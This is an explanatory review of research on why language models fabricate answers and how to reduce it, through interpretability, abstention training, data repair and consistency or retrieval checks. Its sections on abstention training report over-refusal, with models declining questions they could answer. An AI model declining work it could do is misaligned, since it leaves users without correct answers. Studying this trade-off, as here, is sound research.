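In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters can tell which questions to decline. In one method, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Both methods worked fairly well. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, though they were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability of a correct answer rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

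These are old models, and the researchers had to train the second kind of prediction on a record of each model's right and wrong answers. The result shows that a model contains information about its own knowledge, but not that it uses this information when it responds.

Later researchers tested this by changing the model's internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. They gave the models the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities, sorted by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were active mainly for names the model knew, and others mainly for names it didn't, across all four types.

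The researchers found "known" and "unknown" features with autoencoders trained on the base model. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature in the chat version, it refused questions it could otherwise answer. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented details about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal of familiarity, which post-training then connects to refusal.

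Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports a similar arrangement in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that makes the model decline to answer is active by default. When the prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the suppression, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

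The refusal can also be wrongly suppressed when researchers don't intervene. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's summary, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. They attribute the mistake to his familiar name, which turned off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. This may be one reason models invent references. It would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the real researchers named in invented references have published more than average, although prolific authors are also more likely to come up anyway.

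These experiments are strong evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that "I do not know" corresponds to nothing inside a transformer. Ackermann and Emanuilov might reply that the features detect only how familiar a name is, which is a fact about text. That may well be correct, but a familiarity signal is enough for a model to learn to abstain better than at random. The signal can mislead, though, because a model may have learned to recognize a name without learning the particular fact someone asks for. The evidence also comes from only a few models and mostly from questions about named things, and Anthropic's method captures only part of what happens inside Claude.

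So language models can recognize when they don't know something, but imperfectly. Incentives influence whether a model acts on that recognition, but improving the incentives helps less when the recognition is inaccurate.

### Having the facts but not using them

Models sometimes make errors even when they have the facts, as with the pairs of scientists in a study by Hu and colleagues. One question describes a physicist in terms that fit both Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, except that he never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers also ask separately whether each man won that prize. A model that answers both of these questions correctly has the facts it needs to choose Witten.

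They tested each model at two levels of reasoning, with web search switched off.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were right | Share of wrong choices with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
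| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |

*Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have affected its results.*

In 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, the model had answered both factual questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings had no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could evidently compare two people when given the facts, but they had more trouble recalling the deciding fact and applying it at the same time.

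Missing knowledge still mattered. Claude at low reasoning chose wrongly on 40% of questions when it had missed at least one of the two facts, and on 19% when it had both. Hu and colleagues attribute at most 5.5% of errors to complete ignorance, because models rarely got both factual questions wrong. That limit is probably too low, because the right answers to the two factual questions are always opposite, so a model that lacks both facts and says "no" to both questions will still get one right.

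Hu and colleagues argue that a language model favors whichever of two candidates has the more common association in the training text. Their explanation depends heavily on a mathematical model that assumes the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the candidates, which means assuming that the language model largely ignores the deciding evidence. They also couldn't count associations in the companies' private training data.

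The results do rule out a simpler version of this explanation, that models just prefer famous people. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in these cases and 13.5% in the others. If associations are responsible, they must be more specific, such as between a person and a prize.

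A second set of 500 questions needed no recall of obscure facts. In one question, someone at a vehicle inspection has to take a trailer to a tester for a brake check and asks whether to tow it or walk over without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The wrong answers weren't fabrications, but they show that a familiar association can override information in the prompt.

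This study supports the ability explanation if a lack of ability includes failing to retrieve or use facts. It counts against the narrower claim that models fabricate because they don't have the facts. It gives less support to the idea of a fixed architectural limit, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made about a quarter as many errors at high reasoning as at low reasoning. But extra reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.2 and didn't help Gemini.

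The study can't test the incentive explanation, because the models had to choose one of two names. Hu and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain. Still, one of their results suggests a limit to what incentives could achieve. They used measures of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's uncertainty to predict which of its answers were wrong, and these scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that examined the model's internal activity reached 0.66 at best. If a model shows little sign of uncertainty when it makes this kind of mistake, rewarding it for abstaining when uncertain won't prevent many of them.

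### Which errors each explanation covers

A full explanation of a fabrication covers both why the model didn't produce the right answer and why it produced a wrong one instead of abstaining. Much of the dispute comes from assuming that an explanation of one also explains the other.

| Error | Why the right answer was missing | Why the model gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| An obscure person's birthday | The training text probably never gave it, or gave it once | Training and scoring favour giving a date |
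| The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | The model sees tokens, not letters | Probably the same habit of answering |
| An invented reference | Probably poor storage or retrieval | The prompt or a familiar name prompts an answer |
| The wrong scientist of two | Often, the model had the facts but didn't use them | It had no option to abstain, and may have shown little doubt |

The ability explanation best fits letter counting and the pairs of scientists. Changing the reward would not by itself give a model access to the letters in a word, and a model that shows no doubt has no signal to hold back an answer. The incentive explanation best fits cases where a model can detect that it lacks a fact but answers anyway. GPT-5-mini is a good example, because when it was told to guess, most of its additional answers were wrong.

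Both explanations predict errors on obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues expect errors where a fact follows no pattern and rarely appears in the training text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov expect them where the training text is sparse. Mohsin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to learn unrelated facts grows with the number of facts, and present this as a limit on ability. Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why prediction training produces falsehoods. Evidence that models make more errors on rare facts, or that a database helps, therefore supports both explanations equally.

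The two explanations predict different results when the incentive changes and the model's knowledge stays the same. If Ackermann and Emanuilov were right, the new abstentions should replace right and wrong answers almost at random. But when Gao and colleagues penalized errors, Llama withheld most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones, so inability can't fully explain the wrong answers it had been giving.

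## How far does changing the training data reduce fabrication?

Developers can also try to reduce fabrication by changing the examples a model learns from, without changing the loss or rewards. In fine-tuning experiments, this has sometimes removed more than half of the wrong or unsupported statements, but usually some correct ones too. There is much less evidence for pretraining, because the experiments described here measured general test scores instead of fabrication.

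An intervention can reduce fabrication without removing its original cause. A model that learns to say "I don't know" may stop inventing dates whether the cause was pretraining, rewards or poor recall. An experiment gives better evidence about the cause if it removes one suspected cause from the data and changes nothing else, but few of these interventions do that.

### Filtering and labelling the pretraining text

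Developers usually filter web text with a classifier that scores each page for quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a public collection with scores from 0 ("not educational") to 5 ("highly educational"). The classifier that produced them was trained on 450,000 web samples rated by a Llama 3 model. A classifier like this can reject spam, but it doesn't check whether facts such as birthdays are correct.

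An alternative is to keep the text and tell the model where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They computed the loss only on the document itself, so the model learned to use the address but not to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. They compared this method with filtering and with using more text, in models of 1.6 billion parameters.

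| Pretraining text | Average on ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Filtered to the best 70% of a larger pool | 56.0% | 37.8% |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| Source addresses added, 160 billion tokens | 56.7% | 38.5% |

The gains on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, are small enough to be due to chance, because the test has only 817 questions and each kind of training was run only once. Adding more unfiltered text also helped exactly as much as filtering did. This comparison is slightly unfair to filtering, because the same classifier had already selected the standard text from a larger collection. In all ten tests, the model chooses among supplied answers, so it has no opportunity to fabricate.

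The model did learn that sources differ. When the researchers put the address of a trivia website in front of common-sense questions, it got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. A developer could therefore keep unreliable text in the training data and steer the model away from it later. The level of detail in the labels seems to matter. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality labels let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match the results of ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. This suggests that a plain "reliable" or "unreliable" tag might not help, although this experiment, too, measured general performance rather than fabrication.

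Image captions are easier to filter for truth than web pages about strangers' lives, because each caption comes with a picture to check it against. *OVFact* (2025) describes a filter that checks captions for objects absent from the picture. A model trained on the fifth of the captions that passed made fewer false claims about images in the examples shown, and its descriptions left out no more than before.

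Adding expressions of uncertainty to the pretraining text is hard. Kalai and colleagues' reasoning implies that these expressions would have to accompany the facts that the trained model will fail to store, and a developer can't test which facts those are before training the model.

Vempala told IBM that another possibility is to penalise "I don't know" less than other wrong predictions during pretraining. This would change the objective rather than the data, reducing the model's loss when it puts probability on "I don't know" where a writer had given a date. Vempala warned that the change "might have other undesirable consequences". He said researchers don't fully understand why the standard loss works so well for generating whole documents, so it is unclear whether altering it would make models worse overall.

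### Repairing unsupported answers

Dziri, Milton and colleagues audited unsupported replies but had no cleaned dataset for comparison. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) made one by paying workers to edit conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers replaced unsupported claims with material from the passage, in their own words. If the passage didn't answer a question, the reply had to admit this and then offer something from the passage. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks, "Do you surf?" In the original reply, the writer claimed to absolutely love it. The edited reply explains that a bot can't surf, then describes what surfers do.

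The workers changed 85% of the replies. In a later check of 500 of these replies, 94.4% were faithful to the passage, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a Google model released in 2019, on either the repaired or the unrepaired replies. Three people judged each of 200 responses from each version of the model.

| Conversations used for testing | Hallucinated after training on unrepaired replies | Hallucinated after training on FaithDial |
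|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |

*In the last two rows, the unrepaired replies came from the same dataset as the test.*

This is good evidence that the unsupported replies caused some of the hallucination, because the starting model was the same and the repaired dataset was only about a third as large. Repair also worked better than automatically removing training examples with unusually high loss, after which 42.5% of responses were still hallucinated. But the workers removed unsupported claims and added admissions of ignorance at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

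Repairing the training data did not eliminate hallucination either. About 6% of the repaired replies were hallucinated, but the T5 model trained on them hallucinated in 23% of its responses. The additional hallucinations must have another source, such as T5's earlier training or its difficulty in following a passage. An automatic detector built from the same data flagged only 4.3% of the model's responses, so studies that rely on such detectors alone may underestimate hallucination.

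When T5 was trained on the repaired data, judges rated its faithful responses in similar conversations as more cooperative, at 3.6 out of 4 compared with 3.0. But on TopicalChat, its cooperativeness score fell from 3.5 to 3.1. Repair is also slow and requires a passage to check each reply against.

### Teaching a model to decline

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a model's mistakes to build examples of uncertainty for questions that come without a passage. They asked the model every question in a training set once and compared its answer with the correct one. Then they fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. They used the ordinary loss for predicting text.

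They tested the method on three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Models trained with it refused 87% to 99% of questions based on false premises or invented concepts. With ordinary fine-tuning instead, the same models refused 1% to 35%.

Zhang and colleagues blame hallucination on ordinary fine-tuning because it makes a model answer every question. Their results suggest that this is at most part of the cause, since the models refused only 2% to 28% of the same questions before any fine-tuning, although the prompt allowed them to refuse. Their success does show that a model trained with the prediction loss can learn to decline, provided the training data has examples of declining in suitable places.

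A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too many questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the questions that a model is willing to answer, so a model that attempted only the easiest ones would look better than it is. They also rank all the answers by confidence and check whether the correct ones come first. By that measure, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on subjects covered in training, though often by less than a point. On new subjects, it did better in four of six comparisons and worse in two.

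### Why the labels belong to one model

Labels of this kind are specific to one model. Suppose a model knows the answers to six of ten questions. A developer correctly labels those six with their answers and the other four with "I don't know", then later reuses the file for a newer model that knows the same six answers and two more.

| | Six questions both models know | Two that only the newer model knows | Two that neither knows |
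|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the file | The answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Right label for the newer model | The answer | The answer | "I don't know" |

Half of the "I don't know" labels are now false. If the newer model learns the file exactly, it answers six questions and declines four, when it could have answered eight. It may also decline questions outside the file that it could answer, because two of the eight questions it can answer are labeled "I don't know" and nothing may distinguish them from the other six. If it learns to decline a quarter of the questions it can answer, then out of 1,000 new questions, of which it can answer 800, it will decline 200 that it could have answered, without avoiding any additional errors.

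Reusing labels in the other direction causes a different problem. A file made for the newer model includes answers to two questions the older model can't answer, so training on it gives the older model practice at answering without the facts. The newer model may also not know everything the older one does. The eight questions it can answer could include all four that the older model missed. Every "I don't know" in the older model's file would then be wrong for the newer model, and two of the answers in that file would be unfamiliar to it.

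Even for one model, which questions count as unknown depends on the prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that receive retrieved documents. The labels then have to reflect what the model can answer with those documents, which isn't the same as what it can answer without them.

### Too many refusals

Labels that are correct for the model being trained can still make it refuse too much. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. In the abstention datasets, four in five examples had the answer "I don't know".

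| Version of the model | TriviaQA: right / wrong / declined | Natural Questions: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% / 33.2% / 0% | 40.3% / 59.7% / 0% |
| Original, told it may decline | 53.9% / 20.8% / 25.3% | 31.1% / 38.6% / 30.3% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 55.0% / 38.1% / 6.9% | 21.0% / 48.5% / 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned with abstention labels | 45.4% / 13.2% / 41.4% | 17.2% / 25.6% / 57.2% |
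| Fine-tuned with revised labels | 43.5% / 10.9% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 27.5% / 53.5% |

On TriviaQA, the abstention labels removed 60% of the original model's wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. The original model had twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the labels removed slightly more right answers than wrong ones overall. The trained model is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

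The results on Natural Questions look worse. The trained model gave 57% fewer right answers and 57% fewer wrong ones than the original model, the pattern expected from declining at random. Part of the loss came from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning on answers alone cut right answers from 40% to 21%. Compared with the model fine-tuned on answers alone, the one trained with abstention labels gave 47% fewer wrong answers and only 18% fewer right ones, so some ability to choose what to decline did carry over to the new questions. But the fine-tuning did so much other damage that telling the original model it could decline worked about as well. That instruction left more right answers and more wrong ones, with about the same gap between the two.

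Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the excess refusals. Questions that the model represents almost identically can get opposite labels because it happened to answer one and miss the other, and it may then decline both. The labels also go out of date during training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on multiple-choice exam questions it already answered well, its probability of choosing the right answer rose on up to 69% of the questions it had been likely to miss. On TriviaQA, the figure was 12% to 23%. A rise doesn't mean the model now knows the answer, so these figures overstate how many labels become false, but some of the "I don't know" labels evidently do.

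They revised the labels to leave out questions on which the model is improving. Of the rest, they keep the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. They intended this to fix over-refusal, but in most of their tests it mainly reduced errors further. On the exam questions, wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%, but right answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%.

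The proportion of refusals in the data may matter as much as which examples they are attached to. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the small Granite model on R-Tuning labels before training it with abstention rewards. After the fine-tuning, about 60% of the model's responses were "I don't know". By the end of training, it got 21% of maths problems right and 34% wrong. It had done better on both measures when they put "I don't know" on a random 30% of the examples instead. It is surprising that random labels worked better than targeted ones, because Kang and colleagues found that random labels teach a model to abstain on familiar questions too. Jha and colleagues think the high number of refusals caused the worse results, and suggest keeping refusals to between 20% and 30% of the examples. Their test set was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

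Released chatbots also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and learning this can interfere with learning to say "I don't know." *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching safety refusals first and "I don't know" second substantially reduced both general ability and the number of correct answers. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and kept most of their abilities.

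### Examples the model could have written itself

Instead of adding refusals, a developer can avoid training examples that contain unfamiliar facts. For long answers, one way to do this is to have the model write the examples itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on biographies with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base model got 39.1% of its facts right, or 55.4% if it could consult retrieved documents. Fine-tuning on the biographies written with those documents lowered the share of correct facts to 35.7%, the result that Gekhman and colleagues cite, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies the model wrote without them.

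That difference is small, but it became large when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected biographies. When the preferred biography came from the model with documents and the rejected one from the model without them, only 23.5% of the claims were true after training. The figure was 41.6% when both biographies came from the model without documents and an automatic fact-checker chose between them.

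The full method is for a general assistant, which has to handle requests for stories as well as facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues started with 3,200 instructions and human-written answers, and used a model to identify which instructions called for facts. For those, they replaced the human answers with ones the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model wrote from memory when prompted with five similar examples. They kept the human answers for the other instructions.

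| Fine-tuning answers | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The model's own, where facts matter | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

The model stated about one fewer true fact per biography and seven fewer false ones. An automated judge found its responses to general instructions as good as before, preferring them 51% of the time. On another set of knowledge questions, though, the share of true facts hardly changed (54.4% and 54.2%).

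The best-known result from *FLAME* is a 5.6-point gain in factual accuracy on biographies after preference training, from 42.3% to 47.9%. Part of that gain comes from an added reward for factual accuracy. With the ordinary reward, changing only the fine-tuning answers raised accuracy from 42.3% to 46.3%.

These results fit Schulman's idea that unfamiliar answers teach a model to invent. But the human answers also led the model to write longer biographies with more claims, which could lower accuracy for a different reason. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) controls for this by matching the number of claims across its main training sets. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters, either on Wikipedia text or on the models' own biographies with some claims removed. One filter kept the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. Another used a probe,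 a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

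*Share of claims in new biographies that were true.*

The claims chosen at random must have included many false ones, yet training on them worked about as well as training on Wikipedia text for Mistral and better for the other two models. So the truth of the examples mattered less than whether they matched what the model would say anyway. An exception was definitions of medical terms, where Wikipedia text did better than random claims in two of the three models. Training on the claims selected by the probe worked best in nearly every test, even though the probe let through more false claims than the check against Wikipedia did.

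The probe's success is further evidence that models hold some information about which of their claims are true. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliar facts caused the fabrication. The filters ranked the model's own claims and kept the most likely ones, whereas the Wikipedia text contained only the first few claims in each article, so the trained model may have learned to stick to safe statements. Training the probe also requires some checked facts, which in this case came from articles about 250 people.

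This fine-tuning also removes detail. Before it, a biography from Mistral contained about 63 claims, of which roughly 19 were true. Afterwards, a biography contained about 10 claims, of which roughly 8 were true, and Mistral declined to write one in 29% of cases.

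## How does correcting outputs after generation compare with changing the data?

A language model can still fabricate after training, and most people who use a commercial chatbot can't retrain it. They can correct its outputs instead, for example by comparing several answers, having the model question its own draft or checking the draft against documents. Researchers have tested these methods many times, but have rarely compared them with changes to the training data using the same model and questions.

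### Asking the same question several times

A model that has stored a fact will usually repeat it when someone asks again, while a model that is guessing will often give a different answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea. They give the model the same prompt 20 more times, then ask a language model whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. A sentence's score is the average over the $N$ new passages:

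$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

They tried this and four other ways of comparing the passages on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT picked out these sentences considerably better than methods based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own words. It also works when a company hides those probabilities, because it needs only the text. But checking an article of average length, about eight sentences, takes 20 extra articles and about 160 yes-or-no judgements.

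Comparing answers is harder than it sounds, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort ten answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the method, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the semantic entropy is

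$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If all ten answers name Portugal as the home of fado music, the entropy is 0. If five answers agree on one place, three on another and two on a third, it is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms). If all ten differ, it is 2.30. A system can decline to answer when the entropy is high.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, including versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. With semantic entropy, this happened 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for a method that ignores meaning and uses the probabilities of the exact words. Random scores would give 50%.

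The method can group answers incorrectly. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the answers as different and flagged a correct response. Long responses also need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ only because they cover different parts of that person's life. The researchers split each GPT-4 biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions.

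### Two answers from four frontier models

These early tests used models that are now old. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler consistency check on four much stronger ones. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. The same model then read the question and both answers and judged whether the answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

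| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

*Results without and with the check. The last three columns follow from the published scores by arithmetic.*

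The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each lost about a seventh of their right answers, and Grok 4 lost more than a quarter. Claude Opus 4.5 lost fewer right answers, but the check removed only a third of its wrong ones. Claude had already declined to answer a third of the questions, which may have included many on which its answers would have disagreed.

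The check also removes some right answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and each of three wrong answers 10% of the time. Two independent attempts will both be right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and will agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1). The check therefore cuts wrong answers from 30% to 3%, but it cuts right answers from 70% to 49%, because a right answer is discarded when the other attempt is wrong.

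Each of these models would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard after adopting the check, but higher under an open rubric, where the question states how answers are scored.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
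| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

*Scores without and with the check. The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer.*

The accuracy gain in the second column, unlike the others, comes from giving each model a second attempt. The question there included an instruction always to guess, so abstaining made no sense, and Kalai and colleagues instead had each model choose the better of its two answers.

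The net score also rose when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to make the check worthwhile. For GPT-5, the check reduces right answers by 7 points and wrong answers by 30, so it raises the net score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half a point. With an open rubric, a developer who uses two answers sensibly also no longer has to accept a lower accuracy score for doing so.

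These results also allow a rough comparison between checking a model's answers and telling the model the penalty for an error. For GPT-5, stating the penalty raised the net score from 5 to 18, while checking alone raised it to 28. Checking also helped Gemini 3 Pro more, but the two methods worked about equally well for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Using both gave the best score for all four models, although GPT-5 scored only 2 points higher than with checking alone.

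### Having a model question its own draft

Withholding a response that is only partly wrong also discards the correct parts. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to revise the response instead. The model writes a draft, then writes questions to test the draft's claims. It answers those questions separately and uses the answers to write a corrected version.

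For example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When ChatGPT answered separate questions about where each was born, it correctly gave Chicago and Boston, and the final list left both out.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, a base model from 2023. When the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city, the method cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. On questions with several short answers, the method found more of the right answers and made fewer errors. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography therefore had roughly half as many false claims and lost only about half a true claim.

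The model corrects its draft better when it can't see the draft while answering the test questions. In biographies, 60.8% of claims were true when the model wrote the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view, and 63.7% were true when it answered each question in a separate prompt. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised this to 71.4%. Yes-or-no questions worked less well than open ones, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims phrased as yes-or-no questions, whether or not they were true.

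Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual test questions correctly, so it often had the information it needed to reject a name it had just given. Part of the gap exists because recalling where a given politician was born is easier than recalling politicians born in a given city. Still, the result suggests that a lack of facts is not the only reason models fabricate.

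The method can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On very rare facts, a version of Perplexity AI that searched for documents did better than Llama 65B with the added checks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model without outside information may confirm its own wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. The paper combines the method with retrieval.

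### Checking a draft against documents

Another way to correct a draft is to look up its claims. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) does this for text from any language model. A model writes questions covering each claim in the draft. The system searches Google for each question, takes the top five pages and keeps the most relevant passage. A model then compares the draft with each passage and edits the draft only where they disagree.

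One example that the researchers wrote to guide the system has a draft in which the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. According to an article, the average is about two hours. The correction changes only the time in the paragraph.

An editor could make a draft fully supported by replacing it with a copy of any page it found. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the draft survives. If $x$ is the draft, $y$ is the revision, and $\text{Lev}(x,y)$ is the number of single-character changes between them, the score is

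$$\text{Pres}(x,y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\, 0\right)$$

A revision that changes 10 characters in a 200-character draft scores 0.95. If people judge that the revision changed the draft's intent, its combined score is zero, however small the edit. RARR increased the share of text supported by sources in drafts from several large models of the time, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It also preserved much more of the original text than earlier editing systems did.

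Newer systems apply the same idea to responses that a model has written using retrieved documents. *PAVE* (2026) describes one that extracts the relevant statements from the documents and checks whether they support the draft's conclusion. This differs from checking whether several answers agree, because a model can repeat a claim that no document supports.

### Falsehoods that pass the check

A consistency check works best on the errors that Kalai and colleagues' theorems predict. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, two attempts will agree only once in 365 times. But if it gives the same false answer 98% of the time, two attempts will agree on that answer about 96% of the time, and the check will miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

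Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

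In four mid-sized models, the researchers then compared ways of detecting each kind of error. As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

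*Ranges over four models and two sets of questions. The probes were trained on the same kind of question as the test.*

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, which are defined as errors on which all the samples agree. It can even do worse than chance, because right answers sometimes vary a little while these errors don't. The probe results are more informative. The probes did much better than chance on these errors, so a model's internal activity often contains some sign of an error that its answers don't reveal.

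A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Popular misconceptions are probably an exception, because models trained on similar text would learn many of the same ones. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of self-consistent errors, but they didn't test what causes them.

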